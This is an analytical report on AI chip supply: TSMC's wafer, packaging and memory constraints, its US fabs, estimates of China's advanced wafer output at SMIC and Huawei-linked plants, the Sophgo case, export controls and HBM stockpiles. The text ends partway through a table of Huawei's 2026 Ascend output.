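The scarcest input has changed about once a year. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, and the four designers together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC roughly doubled that capacity during 2025, and memory became the tighter constraint. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027 and the supply of advanced logic to become a more serious problem as AI chips moved to 3 nm.

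Chiam and colleagues thought in March 2026 that logic had already become the main limit. TSMC had been slow to expand. AI demand took off in late 2022, but TSMC's yearly capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025. More money couldn't fix this quickly, because TSMC had run short of cleanroom space, the dust-free area where the machines stand. It was moving some production steps to other fabs and running its 3 nm lines beyond their nominal capacity. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two more years.

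They also thought the shortage of CoWoS packaging was easing. TSMC had little reason to build packaging lines for wafers it couldn't make, and designers had alternatives. Amkor, an American packaging company, had packaged H200s for Nvidia, and Google and Amazon were starting to use EMIB, Intel's rival to CoWoS.

Reports from late 2026 support the claim about wafers. At a ceremony in Arizona on 4 December, Wei joked to his customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you" (Mint, *‘No more wafers’*). TSMC gains from talking up demand, but it is also expanding to meet it. It normally stops adding much capacity to a node once it has reached its target, yet it is still building at 3 nm. According to NOWnews, one new 3 nm fab in southern Taiwan should start production in the first half of 2027, and TSMC has added another for the first half of 2028. It is also converting 5 nm machines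 to 3 nm.

Packaging was also still scarce, according to the same reports. In September Chen listed CoWoS as short alongside 3 nm and 2 nm, and in October Wei said TSMC still couldn't meet demand for it despite large capacity increases every year. CoWoS capacity may have grown as fast as wafer supply and still be less than customers want.

Memory also remains a problem. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio approaches four with the next generation, HBM4. Ordinary DRAM has also risen so much in price that it can be as profitable as HBM, so memory makers have less reason to switch to HBM. A designer that secures extra 3 nm wafers in 2027 would therefore still have to find the memory to go with them.

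### What runs in the United States, and what is planned

TSMC's first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona* describes the fab's yields as comparable to those in Taiwan. TSMC says only that the Arizona site will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. Handel Jones of the consultancy International Business Strategies, whom The New York Times interviewed, puts the figure at 30,000, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電在亞利桑那州設廠 紐時：美企未擺脫對台依賴*.

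The Arizona fab's revenue suggests somewhat lower output than Jones's figure. The fab took in just over NT$40 billion (about $1.3 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, according to *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* (何, 2026). At Epoch AI's price of $18,500 for a 4 nm wafer, that is about 23,000 wafers a month, and fewer if TSMC charges more for American wafers. Jones may be giving capacity rather than output, or output may have grown since. The fab, which used to lose money, made a profit of nearly NT$19 billion in the quarter.

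Arizona's 30,000 wafers a month are 10–12% of the 250,000 to 300,000 that Jones gives for 2 nm and 3 nm in Taiwan, though he calls that percentage Arizona's share of TSMC's global supply. They are about 6% of TSMC's capacity at 5 nm or better and 2% of all the wafers it ships, which totalled 4.476 million in the third quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC*.

TSMC has yet to finish the rest of its Arizona site. Most of the dates below come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

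| Plant | Process | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC fab 1 | 4 nm | Running since late 2024 |
| TSMC fab 2 | 3 nm | Building finished, machines going in; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC fab 3 | 2 nm and A16, its successor | Machines due from September 2027; volume production by the end of the decade |
| TSMC fab 4 | 2 nm or newer | Early construction |
| TSMC fab 5 | Not announced | Groundbreaking on 4 December; no production date |
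| TSMC packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction; no production date |
| Amkor packaging plant | Advanced packaging, for Apple | Under construction |

Intel runs a more modern process in Arizona than TSMC does. Its Fab 52 uses 18A, a 1.8 nm-class process, and could handle about twice as many wafers a month as TSMC's first Arizona fab, according to TrendForce (2025), citing Tom's Hardware. Intel could be the largest advanced chipmaker on American soil by capacity, though its actual output may be much lower. It adds little to the supply of AI chips because it uses 18A mainly for its own PC and server processors, and in March 2026 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon were all moving their main AI chips to TSMC's 3 nm process.

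Samsung has been building a fab in Taylor, Texas. In 2025 Elon Musk said the fab would make Tesla's AI6 chip. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has won orders for the AI5 and the AI6, which TSMC will make as well, and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Tesla designs its chips largely for cars and robots, so the Texas plant may supply few chips to data centres at first.

The US government has used subsidies and trade policy to bring these factories in. TSMC secured up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans under the Biden-era CHIPS Act. Under a trade and investment deal from January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion directly in the US, with another $250 billion of Taiwanese investment to bring over other parts of the supply chain. TSMC then raised its planned investment from $165 billion to $265 billion, to cover 12 fabs and packaging plants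 in total, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). President Trump put the planned investment at $365 billion at the December ceremony, but TSMC told Reuters that it was still $265 billion.

Most of those 12 plants have no opening date. TSMC describes six fabs and two packaging plants as current plans and the others as an intention. Over the next few years, it expects to build 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six overseas, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Taiwan's rules require overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind those in Taiwan, partly so that the US and its allies keep a reason to defend the island.

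Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the ceremony that the US would go on to make 40% and then 50% of the cutting-edge chips it needs. TSMC's planned US output alone looks too small to meet those targets for a long time. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*, which predates the latest expansion, gives an eventual goal of at least 100,000 wafers a month in Arizona. If American companies buy 60% of TSMC's advanced wafers, half their demand is already about 140,000 wafers a month, and demand is growing fast. Intel and Samsung would have to supply much of the difference.

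### The share of AI chips made at home

Almost no American-designed AI chips go through all the main stages of production in the United States. TSMC still does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so AI dies made in Arizona are normally flown to Taiwan for packaging. Most of the HBM packaged with them is Korean.

The share of logic dies is higher, but no company publishes it. Apple is the Arizona fab's largest customer, according to 聯合新聞網's *巨頭爭產能 庫克：蘋果是第一個也是最大客戶*, so Nvidia can't be getting more than half of the output, which is 15,000 wafers a month. AMD also makes server processors there, so 5,000 to 10,000 wafers a month is more plausible for AI chips. The four leading designers used about 34,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. If they needed 50,000 in 2026, which is a guess, Arizona would have supplied 10–20% of their logic silicon. If AI demand is closer to the roughly 100,000 that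 Chiam and colleagues' estimate implies, the share is 5–10%.

Lutnick gave a much lower figure in December, less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips that America uses. He meant chips of all kinds and didn't define "cutting-edge", so his figure could be right even if the share for AI dies is higher.

### What a loss of Taiwan would remove

Without Taiwan, American designers would lose all of TSMC's 2 nm and 3 nm wafers until the second Arizona fab opens, and about 85% of its 5 nm and 4 nm wafers. They would also lose nearly all CoWoS packaging, and that shortage would probably be felt first. The first Arizona fab could go on making Blackwell dies, but there would be almost nowhere to package them. Amkor and Intel could take over some of the packaging after months of adapting designs and testing. Cloud providers hold only a few weeks of chips in stock, so new deliveries would dwindle quickly,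 although the chips already in data centres would keep running.

Wafer supply is less of a problem than you would expect from the 6% figure. TSMC's Arizona fab makes 23,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, which over a year is 70–90% of the number the four designers used for all their AI chips in 2025. If the US government or high prices pushed Apple and AMD out of the fab, and someone could package the dies, the US could in principle make almost as many AI dies as it bought in 2025.

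In practice it would get fewer. Rubin, Trainium3 and Google's current TPUs use 3 nm, so their designers would have to go back to older chips or redo the physical design for 4 nm. The Arizona fab also relies on TSMC's engineers and research in Taiwan, and yields would be hard to keep up for long without them. SK Hynix and Samsung could still supply HBM from South Korea if the conflict didn't spread there, but Micron makes some of its memory in Taiwan.

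The second Arizona fab will start making 3 nm chips in the third quarter of 2027. Its AI dies will also have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging until the packaging plants open.

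## How many advanced wafers China makes

Estimates of China's advanced wafer production around the start of 2026 range from under 20,000 to about 50,000 a month. The lower figure fits the other evidence better, but it comes from two anonymous people. SMIC, which makes nearly all of these wafers, publishes its total capacity every quarter but doesn't break it down by node.

### The estimates

The lowest estimate comes from a February 2026 Nikkei Asia article, reprinted in full by KrASIA as *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. Two people told Nikkei that China made fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at the 7 nm and 5 nm level and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. One of them said China aimed to add another 500,000 by 2030.

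Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had published a much higher estimate five months earlier. They put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. Wccftech reported that industry sources had told CSIS that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 by the end of 2025.

The bank UBS gave its clients a figure of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers for 2025, rising to 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* says these figures cover everything from 22 and 28 nm down, which is a much looser definition of "advanced".

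| Source | Date | Cut-off | Wafers a month | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, via KrASIA | February 2026 | 7 nm and 5 nm class | Under 20,000, all of China | Two anonymous people |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 7 nm and below | 45,000 at SMIC by end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 | Capacity model |
| CSIS, via Wccftech | Early 2025 | 7 nm | 50,000 at SMIC by end of 2025 | Industry sources, describing a target |
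| UBS, via Tom's Hardware | Early 2026 | 22/28 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 in 2025; 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 | Industry discussions |

The UBS row may not belong in the table, because its numbers could be the wafer capacity China adds each year rather than its total. Tom's Hardware treats them as the total, but the UBS note refers to the "combined capacity expansion" of several fabs. Reading them as annual additions also fits better with the Chinese target given in the note, 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027. If 50,000 to 60,000 were the total for 2026, China would have to nearly triple it in a year to reach that target. If China instead added 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026, another year at the 2026 pace would bring it roughly to the target.

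### Why they disagree

Excluding UBS, the CSIS and SemiAnalysis figures are reasonably consistent, given that one is a target and the other a model for the same date. Nikkei's figure differs from both. The gap between the Nikkei and SemiAnalysis figures is wider than it looks, because Nikkei's sources were describing all of China and SemiAnalysis only SMIC.

Some of the gap comes from comparing capacity with output. SMIC started the wafers it finished in February 2026 several months earlier, when it had less capacity. JP Morgan estimates that the full process from wafer start to packaged Ascend chip takes eight months. But if capacity was growing by a third a year, as in SemiAnalysis's model, then even eight months before reaching 45,000 it would have been about 37,000, still far above 20,000.

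Missing equipment could explain more of the difference between estimates. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors in early 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment in advance but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so the machines it had bought "may not be able to form production lines this year". He blamed external factors and didn't say which machines or nodes he meant. Tom's Hardware presumes he meant advanced ones, which seems likely, since US rules restrict those most. An estimate based on deliveries of lithography machines would include lines that can't yet run, so it would be higher than one based on finished wafers.

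This could explain the whole gap only if more than half of SMIC's advanced capacity were idle, yet the company used over 90% of its total capacity in 2026. Either a large number of machines are idle because their production lines are incomplete, or one of the two estimates is wrong.

Both estimates could be biased. SemiAnalysis argues that SMIC can keep expanding because the sanctions are "flimsy", and a high estimate of SMIC's capacity supports that argument. Nikkei doesn't identify its sources well enough for readers to tell what they might gain, and a low starting point makes a fivefold goal sound more impressive. Chinese companies' statements don't show which estimate is right. An executive told Nikkei that SMIC doesn't describe any of its facilities as "advanced", and the list of research projects in SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) includes nothing newer than 28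 nm.

### The factories

SMIC developed its 7 nm production in Shanghai. Three people told Nikkei that Liang Mong-Song, a co-chief executive of SMIC, was helping to copy the approach at its Beijing plants. SemiAnalysis also counts Shenzhen among the advanced sites. According to TrendForce, the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026.

These fabs run two main advanced processes. N+2 is SMIC's established 7 nm-class process, and N+3 is an enhanced version that is supposed to perform like a 5 nm process. According to KrASIA, Huawei uses N+3 for the Kirin 9030 phone processor and its latest Ascend chips. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, still calls N+3 "7nm-class" after a teardown of the Kirin. The label makes little difference to wafer counts, because every estimate with a 7 nm cut-off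 includes both processes.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, is starting with almost no advanced capacity. Reuters' sources, cited in heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, say it can now make 7 nm-class chips and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei helped with the process, and the Chinese GPU designer Biren plans to use the line. The rest of Hua Hong's business uses much older technology. *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand* (Feng, 2026) reports that the chairman of its listed company talked about demand for microcontrollers, flash memory and power chips when the company reported third-quarter results.

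Huawei's own plants are the hardest to count. The Financial Times's sources described three plants dedicated to Huawei's AI chips, one due to start production by the end of 2025 and two in 2026. At full output, the three together could make more than SMIC's comparable lines were making in August 2025. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs these plants, but Tom's Hardware says the ownership of two of them is unclear. Patel and colleagues also estimate that Huawei's network spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world.

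Nikkei's sources named two other companies with links to Huawei. PengXinWei runs pilot lines where Huawei develops and tests chips. Dongguan Guangmao, founded in late 2023 with support from Huawei and the city government, aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. Neither company should add much to the 2026 total, because pilot lines make few wafers and Dongguan Guangmao's advanced chips are still only a goal.

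### How many of the dies work

The published yields for SMIC's 7 nm processes differ widely, largely because they are for dies of different sizes. The last column of this table uses the simple yield formula to convert each yield to that of a 400 mm² die, about the size of those in Huawei's Ascend 950.

| Source | Die | Yield | Same defect rate on a 400 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, 2025 | Ascend 910C, 665 mm² | 20% | 38% |
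| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | Ascend 910B, 665 mm² | 30% | 48% |
| Epoch AI, an assumption | Kirin 9020 phone chip, 137 mm² | 70% | 35% |
| Bloomberg | Cambricon's largest dies, size not given | 20% | 38%, if they are also 665 mm² |

CSIS's 20% is the yield of fully functional chips. Wccftech applies it to the 910C, so the table uses the 910C's die size. These figures suggest that between a third and a half of SMIC's 400 mm² dies worked. But the four similar numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because analysts and journalists covering SMIC talk to many of the same people and the sources may not be independent.

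Tom's Hardware, which reports the Bloomberg figure, compares it with yields above 60% in test runs of TSMC's 2 nm process. The comparison means little without the size of TSMC's test die. A process that yields 20% on a 665 mm² die would yield about 72% on a phone chip, so SMIC could also claim more than 60% on a small enough die. Cambricon may be able to salvage some of the failed dies.

CSIS's wafer and yield figures imply far more AI chips than Huawei made. Wccftech calculates that 50,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield would be enough for 400,000 910Cs a month, or 4.8 million a year. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends of all kinds in 2025, many of them with dies from TSMC. A memory shortage limited Huawei's production, and SMIC used many wafers for phone chips, but a sixfold difference suggests that SMIC didn't have 50,000 wafers a month to use.

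### Who gets the wafers

Huawei's phone processors and AI chips compete for the same production lines. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 460 Kirin 9020 dies, of which about 320 work at a 70% yield. The same wafer would provide enough 400 mm² dies for about 25 Ascend 950s, before packaging losses. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its advanced capacity because phone chips made better business sense while yields on large dies were poor. They thought Huawei could quickly shift wafers from phone chips to AI chips. Other Chinese phone makers, such as Oppo and Xiaomi, can still have their processors made at TSMC, which somewhat reduces demand for SMIC's capacity.

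Central and local authorities also help decide how much capacity each designer receives, two people told Nikkei. Huawei gets the most, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Sugon, and then by smaller designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX. Liang and Li (2026) report in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that 15 companies were seeking SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity by July 2026. They consider that capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than China's ability to design chips.

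A rough budget shows how quickly 20,000 wafers a month would run out:

- **Huawei's AI chips: about 6,000.** This assumes Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips in 2026, all with two 400 mm² dies, and the earlier values of 50 good dies per wafer and 80% packaging yield. With 665 mm² dies, the same number of chips would need about 22,000 wafers a month, more than Nikkei's estimate for the whole country.
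- **Huawei's phones: about 10,000.** This assumes 40 million phones a year with a processor the size of the Kirin 9020, which is a guess.
- **Cambricon: about 2,600.** Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026. The estimate assumes one 665 mm² die per chip and a 20% yield, and two dies per chip would double it.

Those three items total nearly 19,000 wafers a month, and a dozen other designers are still waiting. If SMIC could make 60,000 a month in 2026, it would have about 40,000 left over, and the shortage among so many designers would be hard to explain.

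The budget could be too high or too low. Bloomberg's sources gave a lower target for Huawei, up to 1.6 million Ascend *dies* in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc. At 50 good dies per wafer, that would take fewer than 3,000 wafers a month, and the total includes dies already in stock. Patel and colleagues predicted that SMIC would have plenty of capacity for Ascend by the end of 2025 and that memory rather than wafers would be the limit. Huawei might also be using spare wafers to stockpile dies until it can get the memory for them, in which case SMIC's lines would be full even at the higher estimate.

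### What SMIC's accounts reveal

SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and could process 1.117 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). That is about 496,000 wafers of 300 mm. Nikkei's figure of 20,000 advanced wafers a month would be 4% of that total and SemiAnalysis's 60,000 would be 12%, both small enough shares that the total doesn't show which figure is right.

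SMIC's revenue figures give a rough upper limit on how many advanced wafers it sells. The company breaks down its wafer revenue by use, but none of the categories is called AI or data centres. In the third quarter, smartphones accounted for 14.3% and computers and tablets for 18.3%, together about $1 billion. If SMIC counts AI chips under computers and charges $10,000 for an advanced wafer, it sold at most 33,000 advanced wafers a month. The real number would be lower, because phones and computers also contain many chips made on old processes. The $10,000 price is a guess, chosen to be well below the $17,500 that Epoch AI estimates for TSMC's 5 nm wafers.

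A lower price would raise this ceiling, to 66,000 at $5,000 a wafer. The ceiling would not hold if SMIC counts AI chips as consumer electronics, its largest category at 40.6% of wafer revenue. Still, this is one of the few checks based on audited business categories instead of anonymous sources, and it supports the lower half of the range.

 "Audited" holds only for SMIC's annual accounts, though, and the quarterly figures are unaudited.

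The growth in SMIC's AI business is weak evidence about its output of AI processors. Zhao attributed the strong quarter to power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. AI servers need all of these, and SMIC can make them on older processes.

Some advanced production may also be missing from SMIC's accounts. SMIC put $1.3 billion into associates (companies it partly owns but doesn't control) during the quarter, more than the $1.1 billion it spent on its own plant and equipment. 凤凰网 notes that SMIC didn't name the recipients. Some of its associates are investment funds, so the money may not be for fabs. If it is, those fabs' wafers wouldn't be included in SMIC's reported capacity.

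### Can China reach 100,000?

Going from 20,000 wafers a month to 100,000 in two years means more than doubling output each year. In SemiAnalysis's model, SMIC grows by about a third a year, and at that rate the same increase would take five and a half years.

SMIC added about 50,000 wafers of monthly 300 mm capacity across all nodes in 2025 and planned to add 40,000 in 2026, according to MForum.ru, a Russian telecoms site citing Reuters. AnySilicon reports that it added about 8,000 in the second quarter, and SMIC's published totals imply about 9,000 in the third. To supply the extra 80,000 advanced wafers by itself, SMIC would have to use all of its growth for two years. It is unlikely to do that while its older processes are sold out. In August 2026 it was considering more equipment for mature chips that support AI processors, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity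 Crunch* (2026).

The other factories would have to provide much of the increase. If SMIC starts from 20,000 and doubles its capacity as planned, Huawei's three plants together match SMIC's starting capacity, and Hua Hong adds 5,000, China would have about 65,000. If SMIC starts from SemiAnalysis's figure of 45,000 instead, the same plans would give China 140,000.

Estimates based on tool spending are similarly split. *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), a research note from the broker Bernstein, estimates that Chinese companies spent $33 billion on equipment for advanced logic from 2023 to 2025, and forecasts another $51 billion for 2026 and 2027. If the earlier spending bought capacity for 20,000 wafers a month, the next $51 billion would add about 31,000 at the same rate, for a total of roughly 50,000. If the earlier spending bought 45,000, the total would reach about 115,000.

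This calculation is crude. Lin and colleagues say the import figures may include stockpiled machines, and that SMIC will gain capacity without much new spending if it can finish the production lines those machines belong to. Bernstein also recommends shares in three Chinese toolmakers, which would benefit from the spending it forecasts.

China can therefore probably reach 100,000 wafers by early 2028 only if it already has far more capacity than Nikkei's sources reported. If their figure is right, 50,000 to 65,000 is more realistic, and even that requires the new fabs to get all the machines they need. An executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC told Nikkei that expanding quickly would remain difficult under the restrictions.

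The 2030 goal of adding 500,000 wafers a month to the first 100,000 would give China more advanced capacity than TSMC will probably have at the end of 2026. The industry association SEMI expects the world's capacity at 7 nm and below to grow by 550,000 wafers a month between 2024 and 2028, from 850,000 to 1.4 million, according to SMM's *SEMI*. China would have to add nearly as much by itself, without EUV machines.

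## Foreign dies and scarce memory in Chinese AI chips

Huawei shipped about 1.3 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. Chinese factories may have made only a small share of them, because Huawei had obtained enough logic dies from TSMC to build almost all of them. Nearly all the HBM was also foreign, so Huawei's shipments in those years are a poor guide to what China can make by itself.

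### The Sophgo orders

Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020, when US rules began to cover chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since. But in 2023 and 2024 TSMC took orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, for a 7 nm die that turned out to match the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

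Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million dies, and Epoch AI says Huawei paid roughly $500 million for the wafers. If 70% of the dies worked, each wafer would have held about 56 good ones, so TSMC would have made about 52,000 wafers at about $9,700 each. The two figures are consistent, because that is a plausible price for 7 nm, a little over half of Epoch AI's figure for 5 nm.

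SMIC would have struggled to fill such an order. At yields of 18–30%, or 14 to 24 good dies per wafer, it would have needed 120,000 to 210,000 wafers. If China makes 20,000 advanced wafers a month, that is six to ten months of the country's entire output. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025) equates the dies with about a million Nvidia H100s in computing power.

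In autumn 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a 910B and found a TSMC die, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal (2025). TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. In November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any AI-capable chips at 7 nm or better, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same trade blacklist as Huawei. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC should have refused Sophgo's business because the design was for AI and the customer was Chinese.

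Two people familiar with the investigation said in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion penalty is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of $500 million for those transactions. In December 2025, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable" (*Moolenaar*, 2025).

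The department had not collected a billion-dollar fine from TSMC as of February 2026. Evertiq's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (2026) calls that month's settlement the second-largest penalty in the history of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export control office. The hard-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023, so TSMC could not have received a larger fine by then. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren was still citing the Reuters report of a possible fine, in a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

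### The rule on foundries' customers

Before the Sophgo case, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. This test was easy to avoid because a bare die has no HBM until another company packages it. Foundries also had trouble judging a chip's performance from its design file, and some contracts barred them from examining the file.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued that January, relies on things that a foundry can check. The foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below is a restricted AI chip. It can set that presumption aside in a few ways:

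- The designer is one of 33 companies that BIS has approved, such as Nvidia and Apple.
- The designer is "authorized", which at first covered companies based in Taiwan or certain other countries, mostly US allies, without a Chinese parent. The foundry has to vet these customers and report their orders to BIS every quarter.
- The foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished product has few enough transistors.

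The vetting form covers warning signs such as a customer that overpays or gives a freight company as the final destination.

The foundry rule was legally weak because it depended on a worldwide licence requirement in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Warren argued that this let foundries sell to unvetted intermediaries in third countries again. Moolenaar, a Republican, asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule still applied, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). He added that many companies already acted as if it did.

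On 19 November 2026, BIS issued a rule that requires a licence worldwide when a foundry or packaging company transfers certain AI chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorized, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also gives other designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites Nikkei's sources as saying that TSMC held several shipments while it checked them, including some for designers outside China. TSMC has not confirmed this.

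Nobody has shown that Huawei used the 18-month gap to get more Ascend dies. But Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that TSMC was still making Huawei's network switches through shell companies, and had also made its data-centre processors. If so, TSMC was indirectly helping Ascend production by freeing wafers at SMIC.

### Why estimates for 2025 run from 200,000 to 800,000

The Commerce Department projected that Huawei could "indigenously manufacture" at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, according to an August letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 that year. Patel and colleagues forecast shipments of 805,000, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs.

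Much of the gap arises because Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis count every finished Ascend, including those with TSMC dies, rather than only those made "indigenously". Each 910C has two logic dies and each 910B has one, so the 805,000 chips contained about 1.46 million dies. The 507,000 chips that Huawei shipped in 2024 were mostly 910Bs and contained another 500,000 to 750,000. If 80% of chips survived packaging, Huawei used 2.5 to 2.8 million dies over the two years, slightly fewer than TSMC had made for the company.

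SMIC certainly made some of the dies, and Patel and colleagues expected the stock of TSMC dies to last into 2026. But the shipments would have been possible with very few dies from SMIC, so we can't infer from them how many SMIC made.

The Commerce Department's figure is plausible taken by itself. Making 200,000 910Cs takes half a million working dies, which would require 1,700 to 3,000 SMIC wafers a month at the yields above. The other 600,000 chips would then have used about half of the stock of TSMC dies.

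Patel and colleagues still call the 200,000 figure badly wrong, because they think SMIC made far more dies in 2025 than Huawei had memory for. But their numbers conflict. They expected SMIC to make enough dies for nearly 1.5 million chips that year, yet calculated that with unlimited HBM Huawei's total would have been only 1.175 million, even including TSMC dies. They may have mixed up dies and chips.

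So the two sides disagree about SMIC's output as well as using different definitions. Both want tight export controls, and either figure can support that position, since a low one suggests that the controls work and a high one that they need strengthening. Opening a large sample of chips would help to settle the disagreement. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), TechInsights found TSMC dies in a 910C in October 2025, a year after TSMC had cut off Sophgo. But one teardown can't show what share of 910Cs had them.

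### The memory stockpile

HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory because its dies are stacked. The manufacturer etches deep holes through the DRAM dies and fills them with copper, which carries signals and power between layers. It glues each wafer to a carrier to keep the silicon from breaking while it is ground down to about 50 micrometres, roughly the thickness of a hair. Then it stacks and bonds 8 or 12 dies, and one bad layer can spoil the stack. If each layer succeeded 97% of the time (an invented figure), 78% of 8-layer stacks would work, but only 69% of 12-layer ones.

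The established memory makers do this stacking themselves. In China, packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are building lines to do it for CXMT.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024. Patel and colleagues say the restriction covers anything more advanced than HBM2E, an older generation, with full compliance due by 31 December. They probably have the threshold slightly wrong, because the Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled was largely HBM2E, according to Epoch AI, and buyers would have had little reason to rush if HBM2E had stayed legal.

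According to RAND, details had leaked in July, so buyers had plenty of warning. Samsung had failed to win much business from the American AI chip designers and had HBM to sell. Patel and colleagues estimate that it sent 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so the total was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs before packaging losses.

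Some HBM kept reaching China after the deadline. Patel and colleagues allege that two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-working chips that had HBM attached, presumably so that the buyers could remove it. Patel and colleagues thought these shipments had stopped by September 2025, because both distributors' revenue had returned to normal, but said there could be other routes.

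### CXMT's ramp

CXMT will have to replace the stockpile. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI uses these figures as year-end rates and applies its five-month lag, so a wafer that CXMT starts in August 2026 does not count towards Huawei's 2026 output of Ascend chips. These two adjustments cut Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three-quarters.

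In the forecast, HBM's share of CXMT's wafers rises from 8.6% in 2026 to 20% in 2028, which implies that CXMT's total capacity grows from about 350,000 wafers a month to 500,000. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues didn't expect capacity to reach 490,000 until 2030.

CXMT seems to be behind this schedule, given the November reports that China still had no volume production of HBM. It could be running many wafers of an older type, but if so, few of them seem to yield usable stacks.

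Huawei also has to share CXMT's HBM with Cambricon, Alibaba and others. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as the others take more. It assumes that XMC, the smaller memory maker, produces a tenth as much as CXMT and that Huawei gets all of it.

### Where 1.5 million chips would come from in 2026

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 adds up four groups of chips, each with a different source of memory.

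| Chip | Number | Memory | How Epoch AI gets the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Not HBM; possibly CXMT's ordinary memory | Press report of Huawei's plans |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | Stockpile minus estimated use |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | Forecast of memory wafers |
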